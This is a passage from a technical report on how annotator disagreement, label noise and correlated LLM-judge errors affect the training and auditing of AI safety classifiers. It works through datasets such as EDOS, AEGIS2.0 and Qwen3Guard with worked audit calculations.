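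Ghosh and colleagues found a systematic labelling error that collecting more conversations with the same kind of labels would not have fixed. Their annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request could be part of an "unsafe" conversation. When the researchers gave each response its conversation's label, their classifier's F1 on responses was only 0.51 and 0.52 on two tests. They then took the conversations that people had called unsafe and had three language models vote on whether the response itself was harmful. With the new labels, F1 was at least 0.75 on one test and 0.79 on the other.

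Disagreement over values is harder to classify. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and had highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts where annotators split between hate speech and offensive, 73 per cent of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Careless reading therefore probably does not explain most of the splits. The annotators seem to have noticed the same insult but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

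Differences in annotators' thresholds for hate can still act like random error in training. If a project assigns posts to annotators at random, the label on a borderline post depends on who labels it, and the classifier finds no pattern in the variation. But when most of the annotators share one threshold, the majority vote applies it throughout the dataset, and the classifier learns it as the definition of hate.

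### Classifier scores in EDOS

EDOS shows how classifiers perform at three levels of one taxonomy. Kirk and colleagues ran a public competition on it and scored the entries by macro F1, which averages F1 across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Khan and colleagues later improved on the best result at the broadest and narrowest levels. The last row of scores shows their best version for each question.

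| | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Best entry in 2023 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Khan and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Posts for training | 14,000 | 3,398 | 3,398 |
| Training posts in the smallest class | 3,398 | 310 | 47 |

Scores fall as the labels become narrower, and annotators also disagreed a lot about the narrow labels, but the table does not show that the disagreement caused the fall. More classes make any task harder, as the row for guessing shows. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the best 2023 entries reached 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53, so the drop is smaller but remains. The narrower tasks also had only a quarter as many training posts as the broadest one. The smallest class, condescending advice, had 47 posts for training and 14 for testing, yet it counted as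 much towards the score as descriptive attacks, which had 717 and 205. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot separate confusion between classes from the effect of this imbalance.

Mistakes about whether a post was sexist did not lower the scores on the two narrower tasks, because those tasks included only sexist posts.

Khan and colleagues' result suggests that scarce examples and unclear boundaries between kinds mattered. They combined three models and had GPT-4o write extra examples of the five rarest kinds, both with and without each kind's definition in the instructions. On the 11 kinds, the combined models scored 0.52 without extra examples, 0.56 with examples written without the definitions, and 0.60 with examples written with them. The human labels were the same throughout, so noise in those labels cannot have held the score at 0.52.

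The classifiers' mistakes follow the overlaps in the taxonomy. The ten best entries in the competition often confused descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes, and aggressive attacks with the casual use of slurs. They seldom mistook threats for anything else. A test of label noise would keep the posts and classes fixed and change only the labels, for example by training once on unanimous posts and once on an equal number of disputed ones.

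### How AEGIS2.0 reached 94 per cent

Ghosh and colleagues report that their classifier predicted the category of harm with up to 94 per cent accuracy, which looks far better than anything in EDOS. At least three annotators labelled each item in their data, using 12 core categories and nine finer ones derived from free-text answers, and agreed about 74 per cent of the time.

The accuracy figure comes from generous scoring. The researchers reasoned that harm categories often overlap, so they grouped theirs into broader themes and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the same theme as the reference label. They illustrate this with a test set from OpenAI, which has its own categories, and the chart for that set shows 92.08 per cent. If OpenAI's label was violence, they accepted "Violence", "Criminal Planning/Confessions" or "Guns and Illegal Weapons". They accepted "Profanity" for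 sexual content, hate, harassment and graphic violence.

Some grouping was unavoidable because the two lists differ, and a hateful message may well contain profanity. But the 94 per cent accuracy measures whether the classifier found the right theme. The paper gives no accuracy for exact categories, so readers cannot tell how much the grouping raised the figure. The figure is also not comparable with macro F1, because accuracy gives rare categories little weight.

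The finer categories did not seem to harm the broad decision between safe and unsafe. When the researchers listed all the categories in the classifier's instructions instead of only the core ones, average F1 on that decision rose from 0.787 to 0.803. After they added examples of refusals to the training data, the core list scored higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.808 for the full list. Both differences are small, so a developer who needs only a safe-or-unsafe filter is unlikely to lose much accuracy by collecting narrow labels as well.

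### Relabelling hard prompts

*Paved with True Intents* reports a test close to the missing one, but only for the broad label. Its researchers built the AIMS dataset from WildGuardMix, the data behind the WildGuard classifier. According to Ghosh and colleagues, people had not labelled the training part of WildGuardMix. The researchers used three small classifiers to find prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 35 and 65 per cent. Six students then relabelled 1,275 of these prompts on a four-point scale. On the 225 prompts that more than one student rated, their kappa for safe versus harmful was 0.55.

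The students' labels contradicted the original ones on 27.5 per cent of prompts. Of all prompts, 15.2 per cent went from safe to harmful and 12.3 per cent from harmful to safe, so the students were not simply stricter. The researchers then trained the same model in the same way on the same prompts, once with each set of labels. Mean F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students'. It reached 0.822 when the model was also trained on the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted.

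Changing more than a quarter of the labels therefore moved the score by about one point. The model seems to have been Gemma-3-12B, which scored 0.802 before this training, so training on the original labels produced no improvement that these tests could detect. The paper's margins of error for two other models are about ±0.011, so a gain of 0.011 could be due to chance. Still, training on labels with a kappa of only 0.55 did no visible harm and may have helped.

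The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports gains of similar size from cleaning labels. The team trained a model on half the data, used it to correct labels in the other half, then swapped the halves. Average F1 rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points out of 100. Much of the noise was probably not human disagreement, because other Qwen models had supplied many of the original labels.

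### Training on the votes

A developer can train a classifier on the distribution of annotators' votes instead of a single majority label. If two annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the model learns to give these labels probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods on three datasets, one each about logical inference, politeness and pictures. Training on the distribution raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on inference and did not change it significantly on the other two. It also brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. The paper reports an average improvement of 32 per cent on this measure, but the improvements calculated from its results are 32 per cent for pictures, 16 for politeness and 13 for inference.

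The main benefit of training on vote distributions is that the model becomes less confident where annotators disagree. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), another study of images, measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.019 with vote distributions and 0.082 with majority labels.

Muhumuza and colleagues tried the method on hate speech. They trained one model on majority labels and another on vote shares. A third model had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and they averaged these outputs at the end. The table shows results for posts on which annotators were split between the labels "hate speech" and "offensive".

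| Training target | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.595 | 0.710 |
| Shares of the votes | 0.605 | 0.648 |
| Each annotator separately | 0.553 | 0.495 |

Training on votes made the model less confident in its mistakes but hardly more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the annotation and that none of these training methods can fix it. Their measure of accuracy makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because it treats the majority vote of the same three annotators as correct. If 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40 per cent offensive, then when three of them split two to one, the majority will choose "hateful" only 60 per cent of the time. A model that predicted this division of opinion exactly would score 60 per cent on such posts, about what the first two models achieved.

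Three votes also give a poor estimate of a distribution. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, adjusts for this when scoring classifiers on items with three to six votes. One of its methods adds an imaginary vote on each side, so two "yes" votes out of three become 0.6 instead of 0.67, and three out of three become 0.8 instead of 1. Another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each annotator's typical errors and weights the votes accordingly. This method assumes that every item has one true label, so it suits careless annotators better than those who disagree on principle.

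With few annotators, the form of the training data may matter too. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, training on individual votes worked better than training on vote shares in all 12 combinations of method and number of annotators. Most safety datasets have about three votes per item, but this result comes from images and may not carry over to them.

### Falling back on a broader label

A classifier could also give a broad label when it has low confidence in every narrow one. For the loan message, it might assign a probability of 0.35 to harassment, 0.30 to non-violent crime, 0.25 to violation of privacy and 0.10 to safe. No single kind of harm is likely enough to report, but the three probabilities add up to 0.90, so the classifier could label the message "unsafe" without specifying the kind of harm.

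Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tested a fallback to broader labels. Scoring AEGIS2.0 by theme has a similar effect after the fact, but a real fallback would have to output the broader label and lose detail.

The EDOS results suggest two difficulties with falling back to a broader label. Falling back one level helps only if the kinds of sexism that the classifier confuses belong to the same category. Descriptive attacks and gender stereotypes belong to different categories, so a classifier that confuses them would have to fall back to "sexist". The classifier's confidence also has to be low when it is likely to be wrong. When Khan and colleagues examined a model's mistakes on whether posts were sexist, they found that it had assigned most of its wrong answers a probability above 0.9. They interpreted this as systematic bias rather than uncertainty about borderline posts,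 though neural networks can be overconfident for other reasons. Training on the distribution of annotators' votes would probably make a fallback work better, because it lowers confidence on disputed items.

### A middle class

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Operators can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

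Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label comes from disagreement between models, not people. The Qwen team split its training data in two and trained a strict and a loose model on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the strict and loose models conflicted became "controversial". People may often disagree on these items too, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not check this against human votes.

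The team also trained a version without the third label. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the mid-sized model on three sets of prompts, and the average over all seven sets compared.

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "controversial" label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| Strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| Loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
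| Better mode for each set | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

Loose mode gains about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode gains about five on Aegis, but neither mode beats the two-label version on average. The average improves only if one chooses the better mode for each set after seeing the scores, as the team did for its headline averages.

An operator who knows its own policy can reasonably make that choice in advance, and a business and a gaming site may well want different modes. The third label is useful to them because it postpones the decision about disputed content until someone has a policy to apply. The label does not help when annotators disagree about the kind of harm. All three annotators called the loan message unsafe, so it did not count as controversial.

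Annotators chose the middle label "Needs Caution" in AEGIS2.0 themselves, so it records their doubt more directly. Reducing the labels to safe and unsafe for training removed it.

### Reading the policy

Some classifiers read a written policy along with each item, so a developer can change a definition without collecting new labels. For example, a company could state that a veiled threat counts as harassment even when it is also a crime, and the loan message would have one correct label.

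Building a model to follow a developer-supplied policy has shown only a small benefit on existing tests. *Paved with True Intents* reports an average F1 over five sets of prompts of 0.807 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an OpenAI model built for this purpose, and 0.803 for GPT-OSS-120B, a general model of the same size. The specialised model did better mainly on XSTest, which checks whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless requests, and worse on two of the other sets. However, the sets use different standards of harm, and a fair test would give the model the policy behind each set's labels.

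Ghosh and colleagues compared short and long instructions more directly. They trained one version of their classifier with only the names of the 12 core categories and another with full descriptions of what each category allows and forbids. Average F1 was 0.787 with the names and 0.793 with the descriptions. When the training data included refusals, the scores were 0.813 and 0.812, respectively. They suspect that the underlying language model had already learned what the names meant. If so, it may have applied that learned meaning of "harassment", for example, instead of the definition it was given.

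Definitions should matter more for categories that were not in a model's training data. Ghosh and colleagues tested four such categories: financial advice, legal advice, medical advice and requests for explicit images. Extra training on following rules about permitted topics raised F1 in all four, from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice and from 0.699 to 0.772 for explicit images. But the team generated the test prompts to either break or respect the definitions, so the test set probably had fewer borderline cases than ordinary traffic.

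A classifier also handles gaps in a written policy differently from a group of people. If the policy does not say whether a chatbot may change the subject, annotators split, and the developer can see the problem in their votes. A single model may apply the same reading nearly every time. Its labels will then look consistent, and the developer will have to examine the decisions themselves to discover that the policy never covered the case.

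## What divergence does to audits

An audit of a safety classifier compares the classifier's output with reference labels on a set of test items. It usually reports recall, the share of items labelled unsafe that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are labelled unsafe. When a reference label is wrong and the classifier is right, the audit counts a mistake against the classifier. In this section, "top level" means the division between safe and unsafe.

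### Two audits of a perfect classifier

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, and a perfect classifier flags exactly those 400. The reference labels mark 90 per cent of the unsafe responses as unsafe (90 per cent sensitivity) and 90 per cent of the safe ones as safe (90 per cent specificity).

A second audit tests a perfect classifier on one narrow category, such as harassment, which applies to 2 per cent of 10,000 responses. The labels are 70 per cent sensitive and 99 per cent specific.

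| | Unsafe or safe | Narrow category |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that truly belong | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| Of these, labelled correctly | 360 | 140 |
| Other responses given the label by mistake | 60 | 98 |
| Classifier's precision | 360/400 = 90% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Classifier's recall | 360/420 = 86% | 140/238 = 59% |

A reader of the second audit would conclude that the classifier misses four in ten cases of harassment, although it misses none. Measured precision equals the sensitivity of the labels, because the classifier flags only true cases and 70 per cent of those are labelled as harassment. Measured recall is low because 98 harmless responses are also labelled as harassment. These errors affect only 1 per cent of the responses outside the category, but there are 9,800 such responses and only 200 true cases. If 10 per cent of responses were harassment, labels with the same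 error rates would give the classifier a measured recall of 89 per cent.

These error rates are realistic for single annotators. Two people who independently made the errors in the first audit would reach a kappa of about 0.63, the same as the estimate for *BeaverTails*. Two who independently made the errors in the second audit would reach about 0.40. A majority vote of three such annotators would raise the perfect classifier's measured recall in the narrow category to 98 per cent and its measured precision to 78 per cent, if their mistakes were independent.

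The calculation assumes that every response has one right answer, which is doubtful when annotators disagree about values. It also fails for the loan message if the audit accepts only one category, because a classifier that answers "non-violent crime" is marked wrong when the reference label is "harassment", although both descriptions fit. The error rates must also come from items like those in the audit, because labels on borderline prompts are likely to be worse than labels on ordinary traffic.

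### When the classifier shares the labels' errors

Real classifiers make mistakes, and their scores depend on whether the labels contain the same mistakes. The table covers the narrow category again and adds two classifiers with the same sensitivity and specificity as the labels.

| Classifier | True precision | True recall | Precision in the audit | Recall in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 70% | 59% |
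| Errors independent of the labels' errors | 59% | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Same errors as the labels | 59% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The two imperfect classifiers are equally good, but the audit scores one at 42 per cent and the other at 100 per cent. It also ranks the classifier that copies the labels' errors above the perfect one.

Complete overlap is an extreme case, but some overlap is likely whenever the same annotators label both the training and test items using the same instructions. For example, the classifier trained on the whole-conversation labels of *AEGIS2.0* would probably have scored much better on a test set labelled the same way, because flagging polite refusals wrongly labelled "unsafe" would have counted as correct.

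Random label errors tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, and shared errors make it look better. An auditor who sees only the final score can't tell which effect is larger. Having a separate group relabel part of the test set would help, as long as that group doesn't share the first group's misreading of the task.

### Scoring against people who disagree

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) warns that researchers often treat test labels as correct even when they contain errors that can destabilise comparisons between models. Correcting the errors in harm labels would still leave some disagreement among careful annotators. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that trying to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets conceals such disagreement, and that evaluation should take it into account.

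In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of how far scores fall when each prediction is compared with the views of individual annotators instead of one majority label. They used a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which between four and ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not.

The method first separates people's settled views from slips. As an attention check, annotators had sometimes rated the same comment twice without being told, and the dataset contained 100,696 of these repeated ratings. On comments that between 55 and 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time. That rate would arise if each rating had a 17.6 per cent chance of differing from the annotator's usual answer. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the method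 estimates that 54 per cent of the ratings are settled "toxic" views, 28 per cent are settled "not toxic" views, and 18 per cent are slips, which it leaves out.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. It would be perfect on an ordinary test, but against individuals' settled views it had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.49, meaning that about half of the settled "toxic" views concerned comments that most people did not find toxic. No classifier that gives everyone the same answer can avoid this, because agreeing with the minority about a comment would mean disagreeing with the majority.

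A real model's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.51. Its ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a non-toxic one, fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The imaginary majority classifier still scored 91 per cent accuracy at recognising objects in small photographs, so a large drop is not inevitable.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. A different method of estimating slips put the imaginary classifier's recall at 0.62, and counting every rating as a settled view put it at 0.41. Unlike the calculation for the perfect classifier, these scores measure how many people would agree with a decision. That matters to a platform that wants its users to accept its moderation, but a company checking whether a filter follows a written policy needs to know what the policy requires, even if many users disagree with it. The dataset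 covers only toxicity in comments, so it does not show how much further scores would fall for specific kinds of harm.

### Replacing annotators with LLM judges

An LLM judge can label thousands of responses cheaply and apply the same instructions to all of them. But different judges can apply different standards, and how much they differ depends on the kind of harm.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether each of the same GPT-4o mini answers was safe. One set had 300 answers about advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions about people. The other had 56 answers to requests about violence, crime, self-harm and similar topics. The figures below are for English.

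| Question to the judges | Violence and similar: alpha | Raw agreement | Regulated advice and decisions: alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 | 92% | −0.04 | 74% |
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 | 95% | 0.40 | nearly 100% |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 90% | 0.19 | 90% |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed no better than chance about safety. Much of the disagreement seems to come from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe on the ground that a chatbot should not give such advice. If the other five judges had called every answer safe and Haiku had called 79 per cent unsafe, raw agreement would have matched the observed 74 per cent, and alpha would have been below zero. A written rule on whether chatbots may give financial advice could remove most of that disagreement. The pattern was the same in the other five languages tested,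 with alpha on safety between 0.42 and 0.61 for violence and slightly below zero for advice.

Individual judges were not fully consistent either. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same safety verdict in 78 per cent of comparisons between reworded versions of an answer. In one case it called a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, but passed the English original, which also lacked one. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. All six judges predate the strongest models of 2026, which may be more consistent.

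### Three guard models and fraud

Safety classifiers also differ by category, even when their overall figures look similar. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested whether language models answer harmful questions more often when given documents to consult. Three guard models checked the answers: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The table shows how often each one flagged an answer as unsafe.

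| Topic of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged roughly one of the 400 answers about fraud, while the other two flagged around 60 each. This is probably because ShieldGemma's policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them names fraud. An auditor who used its output as reference labels would find almost no fraud in any chatbot's answers, and could not tell from the overall rate of 16.9 per cent that anything was wrong.

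Two models can have similar flag rates but flag different answers. Across all topics, kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard and a little under 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the others. For fraud, agreement between LlamaGuard and WildGuard can be estimated from the share of answers that at least two models flagged, which was 13 per cent. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing, so the other two must have both flagged nearly all of those answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.8. The two models whose policies cover fraud therefore agreed more on this narrow topic than overall.

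### Judges compared with people

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000. Kappa between the judge and the annotators averaged 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators.

Kappa ranged by prompt topic from 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.70 for health misinformation to 0.59 for other misinformation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each figure is based on roughly 300 responses and has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the highest and lowest probably differ, but many of the others may not. The prompt writers had set the topics, and neither the judge nor the annotators chose a kind of harm.

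Some of the disagreement may come from overlapping labels. The guidelines count a clear and appropriate refusal as "safe", but also have a separate label for refusals. In the published examples, GPT-4o labelled a response that discouraged burning down a house "safe" and one that declined to teach shoplifting "refusal". Two annotators could easily label such responses differently without disagreeing about safety.

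GPT-4o's mistakes were also mostly in one direction. In an error analysis of 400 responses, the researchers found that it had labelled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. A count of unsafe responses based on its labels would therefore have been too low by 18, or 4.5 percentage points.

LLMs may still be better than the crowd workers they replace. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared annotations by 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers with those of three PhD students, using the instructions from 14 political science studies. On 20 texts per study, agreement with the students (alpha) averaged 0.33 for the LLMs and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The LLMs agreed more with the students than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies.

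These texts were about topics such as climate policy and gun control, so the result may not apply to safety labels. The students were the paper's authors and had training in political science, but they had not practised the tasks or discussed hard cases. Half of the texts were those on which LLMs disagreed most, which lowered all the scores. Still, the LLMs tended to disagree on the same texts as the students. Clearer instructions for one study raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement with most of the recent LLMs rose too. An auditor could use disagreement among LLMs to choose which items people should review.

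### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If three independent judges are each right 71 per cent of the time, their majority will be right 80 per cent of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Their average accuracy was 71 per cent, but their majority was right only 68 per cent of the time. When one judge was wrong, the others were often wrong about the same pair.

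The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.60 on these pairs. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the researchers calculate an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.60 are worth about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers also created ten judges by running five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each. On a more general dataset, these ten had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues stress that this number describes how much independent information the votes contain, and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

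Treating votes on the same pair of responses as separate observations can produce false confidence. In one set of simulated comparisons, 28 per cent showed a significant difference between two systems when the test did this, but not when it counted each pair once.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap among the strongest models from different companies as among Google's own models. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap more than mixing companies did. Different kinds of systems can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model, and the two kinds of judge agreed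 with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

High agreement between a classifier and an LLM judge is doubtful evidence that the classifier is right. If the judge, or a model trained like it, also supplied the classifier's training labels, the audit may score the classifier as correct when it repeats the judge's mistakes.

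### Correcting a count

Known error rates allow an auditor to correct a total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical testing:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the narrow category above, the labels mark 238 of 10,000 responses, or 2.38 per cent. The formula gives (0.0238 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02, which is the true share. But if the auditor estimated specificity at 98.5 per cent instead of 99, the formula would give 1.3 per cent, which is too low by more than a third. Estimating a specificity of 99 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 safe responses with trusted labels.

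The correction gives a better total but does not show which responses belong in the category. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right answer or have a rule for settling disputes. For contested kinds of harm, the auditor has to make that rule before applying the correction.

Correcting a comparison between two chatbots is riskier, because the judge may grade one chatbot's answers more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions. On biology answers, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one chatbot and 1.38 for another, where 1 means the judge is no better than guessing. Fiedler shows that correcting both chatbots' scores with the judge's error rates for only one of them can make the worse chatbot appear confidently better. The judge therefore needs to be checked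 against human labels separately for each chatbot.

### What an audit can claim

Top-level labels can support a claim about how much unsafe content a filter catches if the audit also reports agreement on safety for each topic. An overall figure could hide low agreement on a topic such as financial advice, where judges may differ on what "unsafe" means. Top-level labels can't support a claim about the kind of harm, however well annotators agree on them.

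To support a claim such as "the filter catches 90 per cent of harassment", auditors need reliable labels for harassment specifically and enough harassment cases. If a test set contains 20 such cases and the filter catches 14, the 95 per cent interval for its recall runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. Where annotators often confuse harassment with blackmail, auditors can report the two as one category, so that the result doesn't depend on which label an annotator chose.

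Label errors distort comparisons between filters less than they distort absolute scores, as long as neither filter makes the same errors as the labels. With the narrow-category labels above, two filters with the same false-alarm rate and true recalls of 90 and 80 per cent would score about six points apart instead of ten, but the better filter would still score higher on average.

For each category, an audit should publish the number of items and the agreement between annotators, with an interval around it. For kinds of harm, it should also report agreement among the items that both annotators called unsafe, and the number of those items. If an LLM supplied the labels, readers need its sensitivity and specificity against human annotators in each category, also with intervals. Publishing every annotator's vote, with names replaced by codes, would let others recalculate these figures and test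 other ways of combining the votes.

The audit should also state the rule that settled disputes, because the rule can change the result. The *IndicSafe* guidelines, for instance, tell annotators to choose "unsafe" when a response feels 60/40 unsafe. Where no rule settles a case, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, with all ambiguous items counted one way and then the other.
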